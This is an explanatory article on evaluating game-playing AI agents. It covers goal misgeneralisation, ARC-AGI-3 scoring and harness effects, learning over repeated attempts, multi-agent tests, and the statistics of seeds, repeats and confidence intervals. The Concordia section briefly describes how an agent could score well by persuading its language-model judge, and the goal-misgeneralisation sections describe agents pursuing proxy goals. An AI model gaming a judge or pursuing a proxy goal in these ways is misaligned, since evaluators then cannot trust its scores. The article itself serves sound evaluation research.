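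Identifying the goal an agent has learned is harder than showing that it has not learned the intended one. The CoinRun agents might have been heading for the wall at the end of the level instead of just going right. Langosco and colleagues ran further tests to distinguish the two, and the results favoured going right. They observed the misdirected behaviour across several training seeds.

### When a failure counts against an agent

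Each change tests for a different kind of dependence:

| Change | What a large drop suggests |
|---|---|
| Sticky actions | The agent relies on exact timing or a memorised sequence |
| New levels from the same generator | It has learned details of its training levels |
| New colours or slightly moved objects | It relies on exact appearance or position |
| An easier rule or a missing cue | It relied on the cue, or on a tactic that suited only the old rule |
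| A moved goal | It pursues something that used to coincide with the goal |

A drop supports these explanations only if the researchers changed one thing at a time. If they moved the coin and also changed the colours, an agent that missed the coin might not have recognised it.

Whether a failure is a fair criticism depends on what the developer claimed. A Pong agent's failure against a motionless opponent refutes the claim that it has learned to follow the ball, but not the narrower claim that it gets high scores in the ordinary game.

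The changed game also has to be playable with the information the agent receives. Procgen's designers believe that more than 99% of its levels can be completed, so impossible levels cannot explain a large gap. When the rules change, researchers can check this by testing people, as Blüml and colleagues did, or by training a new agent on the changed game. For example, the CoinRun agents trained with randomly placed coins used the same kind of network and went for the coin far more often, so the moved coin was not too hard for such an agent to find.

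The fairest cases keep the right actions the same or make them easier, as in Pong. Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze is less clear. The agents' scores fell by more than people's, but people did worse too, so some of the agents' drop may reflect a harder maze.

Researchers can measure how often an agent fails within a stated set of changes by drawing changes from that set at random. If they instead search for changes that break the agent, as with the adversary trained against KataGo, they learn only about its worst case.

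### What carries over to language-model agents

The Atari and CoinRun agents were fairly small networks that learned one game from scratch, using only the screen and a reward. A language model starts with broad general knowledge, and its developer can tell it about a new rule. The model can also change its plan during a game when something doesn't work. Results from the small networks therefore cannot show how often a 2026 language-model agent would fail the same tests. Similarly, NYU's summary of Togelius's argument attributes the failures after small changes of colour or position to agents trained by reinforcement learning, and criticises language models mainly for depending on game-specific harnesses.

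In *GTAGym*, Chen, Fang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt tasks from the action game Grand Theft Auto V, such as walking to a destination, chasing a car and landing a plane. They trained the language model Qwen3.8-27B, one of the weaker models they tested, on 50 generated walking routes, then evaluated it on held-out routes in other parts of the city.

| Tasks | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
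| Walking, new routes | 54.2% | 72.9% |
| All other types of task | 31.8% | 34.8% |
| 100 tasks in the original game | 15% | 23% |

The model learned something about walking that applied beyond the 50 routes. Before training, it tended to repeat the same useless action when an obstacle blocked it. Afterwards, it more often tried something else. This also helped with climbing and swimming tasks, but driving did not improve and shooting got slightly worse. In the original game, the difference of eight successes in 100 is promising but could still be luck.

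These figures compare the model before and after training, so they do not measure the generalisation gap, which is the difference between the trained model's success on the 50 training routes and its success on the new ones. The CoinRun agent trained on 100 levels also did much better on new levels than an untrained agent, but it still had a gap of 33 points.

Chen and colleagues also tested a stronger model, GPT-6.1-Sol, with the game running while the model was thinking, instead of pausing as it normally did. The model's success rate fell from 62.1% to 39.8%. The model failed every task that involved following, intercepting or evading someone, but still completed every walking and indoor task. Since nothing else had changed, the drop shows how much the model depended on having time to think.

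A language model's closest equivalent to the Brute's memorised button presses is a remembered walkthrough. Sticky actions would not reveal it, because a model that has memorised the route can easily press a button again. Changing the map or plot would reveal it, as happened by accident when Gemini 2.5 Pro, playing Pokémon Blue, searched for tea, an item found only in later remakes.

Goal misgeneralisation may take a different form in language models, which can lose track of a goal they understood at first. In one of Chen and colleagues' tasks, Kimi K3 correctly identified its destination as a rooftop. After the harness shortened the model's record of the game to save space, the model pursued a driving objective instead, and the original goal later disappeared from its notes. Kimi K3 had lost information it once had, whereas the CoinRun agents had never had any reason to prefer the coin to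 the end of the level. An instruction to collect the coin removes that ambiguity, although an instruction to "beat the level" might not.

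## Unfamiliar games and unfamiliar partners

Language models' training data contains so much about Pokémon that even a version with a changed map is a poor test of whether they can handle an unfamiliar game. *From Gameplay Traces to Game Mechanics* (2026) cites research in which models played known games well but failed when the rules varied. To test whether an agent can learn a game, researchers need games that nobody has written about.

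A new game can also be too similar to old ones. The first two ARC-AGI tests, published by the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation, consisted of coloured-grid puzzles. When the foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, 3 was green and 6 was magenta in the model's written reasoning. The puzzles use these colours for those numbers, but the prompt did not mention them, so the model's training data very probably included the puzzles.

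The foundation's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), explains how such familiarity can defeat a hidden test. A developer can have a model generate millions of similar puzzles, solve them, and train on the solutions. The hidden puzzles then differ only in detail from those the model has trained on. The foundation believes that this happened to its first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it.

### How ARC-AGI-3 works

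The foundation set up a game studio for its third test, and the studio's designers made 135 games by hand. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours. The player has up to five keys and an undo button, and can click on cells in some games. The games come without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. They are turn-based, so speed does not matter.

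The designers avoided words, numbers, recognisable pictures and conventions such as green for "go". Players need only basic ideas, such as that objects persist and that some things move on purpose. The studio considered two games too alike if one program could solve both while being at most half as long as two separate programs. It also ran random moves, up to a million at a time, to make sure that luck alone would not get a player through the later levels.

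The foundation published 25 of the games. It uses 55 "semi-private" games to test commercial models over the internet, which carries a small risk of leaking them, and keeps another 55 for a competition. The hidden games are harder and use many rules that the public ones lack. Public games never count towards an official score, because a program can score 100% on all 25 by replaying the moves of human players, as one released by the foundation does. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Milestone Prize #1* (2026), one prizewinner also found that results on the public games did not reliably predict leaderboard rank.

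ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports scores of 100% for people and 0.26% for the leading AI models. Ten members of the public tried each game, for up to half an hour, and the foundation kept the games that at least two of them finished, so the human score does not mean that a typical person finishes every game. A game that only one person in five can finish would have about a 62% chance of being kept. Many games, however, were finished by six or more people.

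The score depends on how many actions an agent takes, however long it thinks between them. For each level the agent completes, the foundation divides the human number of actions by the agent's number and squares the result. The human number is roughly the median number of actions among testers who completed that level. If people need 10 actions, an agent that also needs 10 scores 100% for the level, one that needs 20 scores 25%, and one that needs 100 would score 1%. An agent that beats the human number earns a small bonus, but it can't score above 100% for a game. Unfinished levels score zero, and later levels count for more.

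The total therefore mixes how much an agent finishes with how efficiently it plays. An agent would score about 63% if it finished every level but took 26% more actions than people, or if it matched people in 63% of the games and completed no levels in the rest.

### From below 1% to 99.9%

In March 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored lower, at 0.43% and 0.18%. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reviews 160 recorded attempts by these two models. The models often noticed what a key did without working out what it was for. They also mistook new games for old ones, such as Tetris, Frogger and Breakout, and wasted moves testing rules from those games.

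In one game, Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while wrongly believing that a click teleported its character. That level could be finished despite the mistake, but the second required knowing the real rule, and the model never recovered. A video of the first level alone would have suggested that the model understood the game.

Scores rose quickly over the summer. The Decoder reported 30.2% for Claude Opus 5 and then 38.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had tested with two settings of its own. OpenAI wrote in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the model's low official scores had puzzled the company. With the new settings, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level on the official leaderboard.

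In September GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with a second one, called the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives the scores on the semi-private games at six levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model thinks before it acts:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
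| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness treats every company's models alike. Between turns, it keeps only the notes the model writes and discards the model's private reasoning. The Provider Adapter preserves that reasoning in a form that outsiders cannot read. When the record grows too long, the adapter also replaces it with a shorter version, a process called compaction.

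Both headline figures are the best of six scores. Picking the best makes little difference with the Provider Adapter, where the six scores average 98.3%, but a large one with the standard harness, where testing only at low effort would have given 17.5%. At the same effort, switching from the standard harness to the Provider Adapter raised the score by 36 to 81 points.

A harness can also raise scores because its developers built it around particular games. Before the launch, the foundation hired researchers to build harnesses while looking at three public games, then tried the harnesses on the others. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one game but stayed at 0% in another. The Provider Adapter, by contrast, uses general features that OpenAI offers to all its customers. According to The Decoder, Chollet considers such settings fair and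 accepts that companies are compared less equally when each uses its own settings, as long as everyone reports the settings and the cost.

ARC Prize will publish both kinds of score. It uses the standard harness to compare models on equal terms, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games even with that harness. The Provider Adapter's score is better evidence of whether Astra can learn unfamiliar games, because the adapter lets Astra keep its reasoning between moves, as human testers did.

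With the Provider Adapter and maximum effort, Astra also used fewer actions than the human median on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the 99.9% result cost $18,817, or about $340 per game, while the human testers cost about $13 per attempted game before bonuses.

The foundation calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation. It does not claim that Astra has artificial general intelligence, which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person. The games have fixed goals, involve no chance, and are far simpler than the real world. The foundation had already said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence.

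### Discovering the rules

A player might fail an ARC-AGI-3 game because it misreads the grid, because it cannot work out the rules, or because it plans badly once it knows them. *DiG-bench* (Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, 2026) is designed to separate these difficulties, using 70 new games made of short strings of text. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. In another, liars start telling the truth when honest characters outnumber them. Many of the games include a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up moves.

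Gemini 3.1 Pro won 18 of the 70 games. When given the rules but no advice on strategy, it won 69, so its main difficulty was discovering the rules rather than planning. The newer Claude Opus 5 won 50 games without being told the rules. Most of the models played each game only once, so small differences between them mean little.

Battleday and colleagues also translated five public ARC-AGI-3 games into text. Gemini 3.1 Pro finished every level of these versions in about as many steps as people, although its official ARC-AGI-3 score was 0.40%. Reading the grid may well have been a large part of its difficulty with the official test, but that test also uses harder, hidden games, and the researchers used a harness that keeps a model's reasoning between moves.

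*ARC-AGI-3* argues that perception was not the limiting factor, because Opus 4.6 could solve some games in their original format with the Duke harness. But that harness let the model use code to analyse earlier frames, which could also have made the grid easier to read.

More elaborate harnesses did not help on the text games. Prime Agent, a product that runs Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but on the two hardest groups of text games it did no better than Opus 5 in the researchers' basic harness. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not benefit from their more elaborate harnesses either. The basic harness already preserved reasoning, which may be most of what a good harness adds in games of this kind. If so, the large effect measured with Astra reflects what the standard harness leaves out more than the value of extra tools.

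Each of the 70 games had at least one player who beat it on the first attempt. This shows that the games are fair, but most of the players enjoyed puzzles, and many people trying a game once are more likely to produce a winner than one model trying it once.

### The argument that AI fails at unseen games

Astra's result conflicts with an argument that Julian Togelius and colleagues published earlier in 2026. They wrote that when a language model is given a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure", as quoted in Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*. Togelius was even blunter in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?* about how models did on a game benchmark he had updated for them. He also co-wrote Li, Lin and colleagues (2025), *GVGAI-LLM*, a benchmark that describes arcade-style games in a special language so that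 researchers can quickly make new ones.

In early 2026, the first ARC-AGI-3 scores and the results in *AI GameStore* provided good evidence for this view. *AI GameStore* tested seven models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on simplified versions of 100 popular phone and computer games. People and models each had two minutes of playing time, and the game paused every second for the models to think. The best model's overall score was 8.5% of the human median.

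That figure is a geometric mean, which gives a lot of weight to failures, and the models made almost no progress in 30–40% of the games. A model that scored 1% of the human median in 35 games and 27% in the other 65 would have a geometric mean of 8.5% but an ordinary average of about 18%, both far below the human median.

The best models no longer face "almost certain failure". Astra finished nearly all of a large set of games it had never seen, and Opus 5 won most of the text games. But Togelius and colleagues propose a standard of learning as fast as a person, which is meant to cover any of the top 100 games on Steam or the iOS App Store. Many of those games take hours, keep running while the player thinks, and involve characters and stories. ARC-AGI-3 games pause for every move, and people who finished one typically took about eight minutes.

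Researchers also disagree about why models have improved. Battleday and colleagues suspect that AI companies now train models in so many practice environments that a new short game often falls between ones the model already knows. ARC Prize's hidden games protect against training on the public ones, but they cannot rule out such broad training.

The ability is useful even if this explanation is right. People rely on experience too, and Togelius and colleagues attribute much of our advantage at new games to it. But a model that succeeds this way may do much worse at a game unlike anything in its training, so researchers should be cautious about extending the result from short puzzles to other kinds of game.

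### Learning over several attempts

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent does on its first encounter with a game. In *Learn2Play Bench* (October 2026), Li, Qiu and colleagues measured how much agents improve when they replay a game. They wrote 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In an office game, for example, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work does not. An agent plays the five hardest games ten times each and the others five times each. Its network stays the same, so it can improve only by using its records of earlier attempts.

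In ten of the games, every attempt is identical. In the other ten, the characters, objects or layout change each time while the underlying rules stay the same. For example, an agent that remembers only which dish a king liked can do well if the menu repeats, but it has to know why he liked that dish if the menu changes.

The researchers set the best possible or best known score in each game to 100 and gave the five hardest games three times the weight of the others. The table shows some of their results. The "learning slope" is the average number of points gained per attempt, found by fitting a straight line to the scores.

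| Player | Best attempt | Average attempt | Learning slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code | 81.8 | 62.3 | 6.59 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 in OpenCode | 80.1 | 61.0 | 5.22 |
| GPT-6 Astra in OpenCode | 76.2 | 56.1 | 5.88 |
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 74.5 | 53.8 | 5.13 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 74.3 | 54.8 | 5.66 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 57.0 | 41.1 | 3.71 |
| Best person at each game | 84.3 | 53.5 | 7.33 |
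| Average person | 43.6 | 31.2 | 2.72 |

A steeper slope does not always mean better learning. Suppose one agent scores 20, 80, 80, 80 and 80, and another scores 20, 35, 50, 65 and 80. The first has learned faster, but its slope is 12 and the second agent's is 15. Readers therefore need to look at the average score alongside the slope.

The agents did learn from earlier attempts. Opus 5 had a positive slope under nearly every method of storing records of its previous attempts, but a slightly negative one when it started each attempt without any records. The best way to store these records is less clear. Kimi K3 did slightly better with the complete history than with four methods that summarise it or extract lessons from it, but Opus 5 scored higher with two of those methods than with the complete history.

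Summaries can do harm. In a game about combining gems, one agent tried a single combination of advanced gems, which failed. Its revised instructions then prohibited all combinations of such gems, including those it had not tried.

The harness also affected scores here. OpenCode is an open-source harness that works with many companies' models, while Claude Code is Anthropic's own harness and Codex is OpenAI's. Moving GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenCode to Codex raised its best-attempt score by 17 points. It had ranked eighth among the 11 models tested in OpenCode, and the gain brought it about level with Opus 5's OpenCode score. Moving Opus 5 to Claude Code raised its score by 7 points and cut the estimated cost per attempt from $2.57 to $0.65. A model's rank in one harness can therefore depend partly on how well that harness suits it.

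To see what carries over to new situations, Li and colleagues compared learning slopes over ten attempts with and without the changes:

| Agent | Same situation each time | New situation each time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 in OpenCode | 4.10 | 3.51 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in OpenCode | 4.90 | 2.23 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenCode | 3.72 | 1.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 2.51 | 2.71 |

When the situation changed, Sonnet 5 improved less than half as fast, while Opus 5 slowed only a little. Logs from the office game suggest this was because Opus 5 had learned which objects on a boss's desk indicated what that boss would reward. When it met new bosses, it usually chose well at once, and it scored 137 points, the maximum. Sonnet 5 tested each new boss from scratch and scored 67. This is only one example of the difference the slopes are meant to detect.

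The main comparison uses one fixed environment seed per game, so each agent's three trials do not show how the agent would perform on other versions of the 20 games.

The comparison with people is also less clear than it looks. Li and colleagues conclude that top human players score higher than the best agent. But they took the highest scorer in each game, from between 21 and 30 students, while they averaged each agent's score over three trials. Picking the best of 25 trials would raise an agent's score too. The average student's best attempt scored 43.6, lower than 30 of the 31 agent set-ups. The students were also not allowed to write code, which some agents used to work out hidden rules.

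### New games in three dimensions

DeepMind tested agents on held-out games before language models could play them. Its 2021 paper *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* describes XLand, a three-dimensional world in which software generates both the terrain and the goals, such as standing near a purple ball while an opponent is not near it. DeepMind trained the final agents on millions of tasks, then tested them on held-out tasks that included hand-made versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag.

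The agents earned some reward in every held-out task that a person could solve. Earning some reward is much easier than winning, since an agent may earn a little by standing in the right place for a moment. The agents in XLand also received their goal in a fixed vocabulary that they knew from training. The result was strong evidence that varied training helps with new combinations of familiar elements, but the agents never had to work out the goal of a game for themselves.

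SIMA 2, which DeepMind described in a technical report in December 2025, plays commercial games from the screen with a virtual keyboard and mouse. It combines Gemini with training on gameplay and follows instructions in ordinary language. In games held out of its training, including ASKA (a Viking survival game) and a research version of Minecraft, SIMA 2 did better than its predecessor but not as well as in the games it had trained on.

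"Held-out" here means only that SIMA 2 had not been trained to play the game. Gemini's training data included a great deal of text about Minecraft, so ASKA is the better test of unfamiliarity. Researchers supplied the instructions in both games, so the tests measured whether the agent could carry out a given task in a new world. Google DeepMind (2026) now describes SIMA 2's play as human-like in No Man's Sky, Valheim and Hydroneer, but SIMA agents were trained on these games, so the description is not evidence about unseen games.

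### Unfamiliar partners

In a game with several players, an agent also has to adapt to the others. Agents that train together can settle on habits that work only among themselves, much as two cooks who share a kitchen learn who steps aside. Such a team may score well in many new environments and still fail when an unfamiliar partner replaces one of its members.

DeepMind's Melting Pot, introduced by Leibo, Dueñez-Guzman and colleagues in 2021, tests how well agents play with unfamiliar co-players. Each test scenario combines a game world with a set of co-players. Developers can train their agents in that world however they like, but never with those co-players. The score is the average reward of the agents under test, ignoring what the co-players earn. The agents under test are heavily outnumbered by co-players in some scenarios and heavily outnumber them in others.

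In the game Clean Up, players eat apples that grow only while a nearby river is clean. Cleaning earns nothing, so each player would prefer somebody else to do it. In one scenario the co-players clean willingly, and in another they only eat. An agent that never cleans would do well in the first and get few apples in the second. Testing it only with copies of itself would reveal neither result.

Writing convincing co-players by hand would take a lot of work, so the researchers trained them by reinforcement learning, sometimes rewarding them for particular kinds of behaviour. This let the researchers build more than 80 scenarios. When they tested standard learning methods, they found weaknesses that were not apparent from the agents' training scores.

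A low score can also mean that the partners were impossible to work with. To estimate what was achievable, the researchers trained other agents directly on the test scenarios. This is a useful check, much like having people play an altered Atari game to make sure it is still playable. The test is still limited because the co-players behave only in the ways their designers thought to train, and people may behave in other ways.

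Language-model agents can not only make moves but also negotiate, so they need different tests. Concordia, another DeepMind project, runs simulations in text. Like the game master in a tabletop role-playing game, a language model describes the situation and decides what happens when characters act. For a contest at the NeurIPS conference in 2024, entrants built agents for situations such as haggling over fruit, choosing a pub with friends and deciding whether to join a strike. The organisers then tested the agents in unfamiliar situations and with unfamiliar partners.

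The players' interests in these situations partly conflict, so an agent does badly if it always gives way or never compromises. The organisers' report, published in December 2025, found that the agents were still far from cooperating reliably in new settings. They had most trouble when they needed to persuade others or enforce a social norm, for example by getting reluctant colleagues to support a strike.

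The contest entries are now two years old, so these results are weak evidence of how well current models cooperate. Concordia's design also has a weakness that Melting Pot avoids, because a language model judges whether an argument succeeds, whereas fixed rules determine how many apples grow in Clean Up. An agent could do well in Concordia by writing in a style that persuades the game master. Researchers would need to repeat the test with a different game master, or with people, to find out whether this happens.

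## Designing an evaluation across seeds and scenarios

Researchers can test an agent with only a few of the possible worlds, rules, games or partners, and have to infer from those how it would perform with the rest. How well they can do this depends mostly on decisions they make before the first run. By then, they should have written down the claim, defined the scenarios it covers, drawn a sample of those scenarios, and fixed the harness and the stopping rule. After running the agent, they should report every launch.

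### The claim and the scenarios it covers

A claim about an agent helps in planning a test only if it is specific enough for a result to refute. For example, "This agent kills the Ender Dragon within 48 hours in more than half of newly generated worlds on Easy" states the conditions, the measure, the time limit and the threshold. "This agent is good at Minecraft" states none of these, so no result could refute it.

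The conditions define a population, the full set of scenarios the claim covers. Sampling from it is easy when software generates the scenarios, because researchers can draw random seeds. It is harder for a claim about video games in general, because nobody has a list of them all. Researchers can instead draw at random from an existing list, such as the 1,000 best-selling games in one shop, and limit the claim to that list. If they pick 30 games they know, the results support a claim about only those 30.

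The population also has to include the variation the claim implies. For example, if the claim is that an agent seeks the coin in CoinRun, it needs levels where the coin has been moved.

The survey *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats skill at one game and transfer to other games as separate achievements. For example, in *SpeedrunBench*, ten models tried to speed up a recorded playthrough of the start of Pokémon, and then one of Tuxemon, a similar but much less well-known open-source game. The models' rankings in the two games were almost unrelated, with a correlation of −0.18. Ten models are too few to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result is a reason not to treat Pokémon as representative of role-playing games.

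Even with a well-chosen population, a passing score may not support a claim about ability if the agent has had access to the answers or the scoring accepts wrong ones. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) lists both problems.

### Dividing a fixed number of runs

Suppose researchers can do only 200 runs. They could run the agent 20 times in each of ten worlds, or once in each of 200 worlds. The second plan gives a much better estimate of the agent's average success rate.

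Suppose an agent wins every run in half of all scenarios and 40% of its runs in the other half. Its mean success rate is 70%. Each scenario's rate is 0.3 above or below that mean, so the between-scenario variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean, is 0.3² = 0.09.

Luck also affects the result within a world. A single run with success probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0 in the easy worlds and 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 in the others. The average, 0.12, is the within-scenario variance.

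If researchers run the agent R times in one randomly chosen world, its average score there has a variance of 0.09 + 0.12/R. Repeating the run reduces only the second part. Averaging over S independently chosen worlds divides the whole variance by S:

variance of the average = between-scenario variance / S + within-scenario variance / (S × R)

The square root of this is the standard error, which is roughly how far the measured average typically falls from the true one.

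| Worlds | Runs in each | Variance from differences between worlds | Variance from luck within worlds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.0900 | 0.0006 | 0.30 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.0090 | 0.0006 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 4 | 0.0018 | 0.0006 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 1 | 0.00045 | 0.0006 | 0.03 |

Ten worlds could easily be an unrepresentative sample. About one time in three, at least seven of them would be of the same kind, and the agent's true average across the ten would be at least 82% or at most 58%. Even a million runs in each world would only reduce the standard error from 0.098 to 0.095.

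*Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025) uses the same formula for question-answering agents. When the total number of runs is fixed, the second term is fixed too, so only adding scenarios can reduce the variance.

### When repeats are still worthwhile

One run in each of 200 worlds cannot distinguish the imaginary agent from one that wins 70% of its runs in every world, because both would win about 140 times. A claim about reliability in each scenario, such as one stated as pass^k, needs repeated runs of the same scenario.

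Repeats also make sense when the claim covers only a fixed set of levels, such as those of Portal. If the ten worlds in the table were the whole game, differences between them would cause no uncertainty, and 20 runs in each would give a standard error of 0.024.

Another reason is cost. A new Minecraft world is free, but a hand-made puzzle game may take a designer weeks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the most efficient number of repeats:

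R = √(within-scenario variance / between-scenario variance × cost of a new scenario / cost of a run)

For the imaginary agent, if adding a scenario takes as many resources as 12 runs, the best number of runs per scenario is √(0.12/0.09 × 12) = 4. If adding a scenario takes no extra resources, one run per scenario is best.

Researchers can also repeat only some of the scenarios. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, tested this on 880 coding tasks with a budget of 1,100 runs. They ran every task once and 220 randomly chosen tasks a second time, choosing all the runs before seeing any results. They measured how much luck affected the scores by counting the tasks whose two runs disagreed. For most of the models they tested, this design gave narrower intervals for the score on that fixed set of planned runs than spreading the runs at random did.

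With 200 Minecraft runs, a similar plan would use 160 worlds and repeat 40 of them. The standard error would rise slightly, from 0.032 to 0.035. The two runs would have different outcomes in about ten of the 40 repeated worlds for the imaginary agent, compared with 17 for an agent that wins 70% of the time in every world.

### Intervals that take account of scenarios

A common mistake is to treat repeated runs in the same world as if they came from different worlds. Suppose an agent plays four times in each of five worlds and wins 4, 4, 3, 1 and 0 times. Treating these as 20 independent runs with a 60% success rate gives a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4/20) = 0.11.

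A clustered interval treats each world as one observation. The five world averages are 1, 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.45. Dividing by √5 gives a standard error of 0.20, nearly twice the unclustered one. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) generalises this calculation to groups of unequal size. On one reading test with many questions per passage, clustering tripled the standard error.

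Zhou and colleagues gave 16 models 99 programming problems, five times each, to measure the effect of repeated runs. Pooling all the runs produced intervals about half as wide as they should have been for a claim about new problems. For a claim about those 99 problems alone, the intervals were about twice as wide as necessary, because pooling treats lasting differences in difficulty as random variation. Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a confidence interval formula with the same pooling error, although their variance formula avoids it. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors from typical language-model evaluations are 40% to 60% too small.

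The usual confidence interval, the average plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, is also unreliable for small samples. If an agent wins every run, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval is 100% to 100% even after three runs. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, recommend other methods for samples smaller than a few hundred, such as the Wilson interval, which is available in standard software. They also found that clustered intervals were too narrow in small samples, so careful calculation can't make up for testing only five worlds.

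If an agent wins 30 runs out of 30, each in a new random world, the one-sided 95% lower limit on its success rate is about 90%. An agent with success rate p would win all 30 runs with probability p³⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.905.

### Comparing two agents

Researchers comparing two agents should run both in the same worlds. Otherwise, one agent could look better only because it got easier worlds.

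Suppose agent A wins in 70 of 100 worlds and agent B wins in 58. If they played in different worlds, equally good agents would produce a gap at least this large about 8% of the time. Now suppose they played in the same 100 worlds, where both won in 53, neither won in 25, only A won in 17, and only B won in 5. The 78 worlds where they got the same result do not help show which agent is better. In the other 22, equally good agents would be equally likely to be the sole winner, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 5 would occur only 1.7% of the time. This is an exact form of McNemar's test, which Mustahsan and colleagues recommend.

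Two games with the same environment seed soon diverge, so pairing two agents' results by seed helps only to the extent that the same worlds are hard for both.

Power analysis estimates, before the test, how many scenarios researchers need to detect a difference of a given size. Miller's formula for paired comparisons is:

number of scenarios = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (V + W₁/R₁ + W₂/R₂) / d²

Here d is the difference to detect, V is the variance across scenarios of the difference between the agents' success rates, W is each agent's variance within a scenario, and R is the number of runs each agent gets per scenario. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 correspond to 95% confidence and an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

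Suppose each agent's success rate has a variance of 0.09 across worlds, its results have an average variance of 0.12 between runs in the same world, and the two agents' success rates have a correlation of 0.5. Then V, the variance across worlds of the difference between their success rates, is 0.09 + 0.09 − 2 × 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.09. To detect a difference of 10 percentage points, researchers need about 260 shared worlds, with one run per agent in each. If the agents were tested in separate worlds, each would need about 330. Detecting a difference of 20 points takes only about 65 shared worlds, because doubling the difference divides the number required by four.

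Miller's example gives 969 questions for a three-point difference, but it contains an arithmetic error, and the formula gives about 730. Few teams could run a day-long game even 730 times. Short tasks can also require many runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimate that they would need roughly 39 to 113 runs of each coding agent to confirm the differences they saw on their flight-delay task.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared many pairs of models and found that randomness in their answers usually mattered more than which questions the test contained, so averaging repeated answers made comparisons much more sensitive. This is because similar models find the same questions hard, so comparing them question by question removes most of the variation caused by the questions and leaves mainly the randomness. Repeats therefore help a lot when the number of questions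 is fixed. When new scenarios take no extra effort to produce, using each run on a new one is still at least as good as repeating an old one.

Comparing many agents brings back the selection problem. Six agents form 15 pairs, and if all six were equally good and the comparisons were independent, the chance of finding at least one false difference at the usual 5% level would be 54%. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, therefore corrects for every pair tested, including any that researchers might not report.

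### Hidden scenarios, preregistration and logs

A hidden set of scenarios becomes a less reliable test each time a developer uses a score on it to make a decision. If a team tests 20 equally good versions of an agent in the same 100 hidden worlds and announces the best score, the winner's curse inflates the result even though nobody has seen the worlds.

Besides the effect of luck, if the versions really differ, the team may choose one that suits those 100 worlds better than other worlds. Repeated testing can therefore gradually fit an agent to a hidden set even if the team never sees it. Organisers can slow this down by limiting the number of submissions, reporting rounded scores, and keeping a second set for one final test.

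Games that generate their worlds from seeds allow a better solution. The developer freezes the agent and publishes a digital fingerprint of its files. The testers then take the seeds from a public random source, such as the next national lottery draw, so neither side can have tuned the agent to those worlds or chosen convenient ones. After the test, the developer can use the worlds for practice, and the testers draw new ones for the next version.

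Preregistration makes it harder for researchers to change the other decisions after seeing the results. The public plan should state the claim, the number of runs, the time limit, the main measure, and how the researchers will handle crashes. They can still run unplanned analyses, as long as they say which results came from the plan.

Complete logs then let readers compare what happened with the plan. In an early part of their study, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka made 116 runs, of which 113 delivered a program and 103 received a score. If they had reported only the 103 scores, readers could not have known that more than a tenth of the runs were missing. They also published every program the agents delivered and gave the reason for each decision about whether a suspicious program had broken the rules.

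### How two game benchmarks handle repeatability and scoring

*GameWorld* (Ouyang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 170 tasks in 34 browser games, such as *2048*, *Pac-Man* and *Tetris*. *SpeedrunBench* uses nine games and measures how quickly an agent reaches a goal. The two benchmarks measure different things, but both control the conditions carefully.

| | GameWorld | SpeedrunBench |
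|---|---|---|
| Start | Configurable, with fixed seeds available | The same state every time |
| Limit | 100 actions per task | Usually 200 rounds of revision when editing a recorded run |
| Source of the score | Values read directly from the game | Number of frames needed to reach the goal |
| Partial success | Share of the distance to the target | Milestones reached |
| Repeats reported | Ten complete reruns for four set-ups | No spread over repeated runs in the main results |

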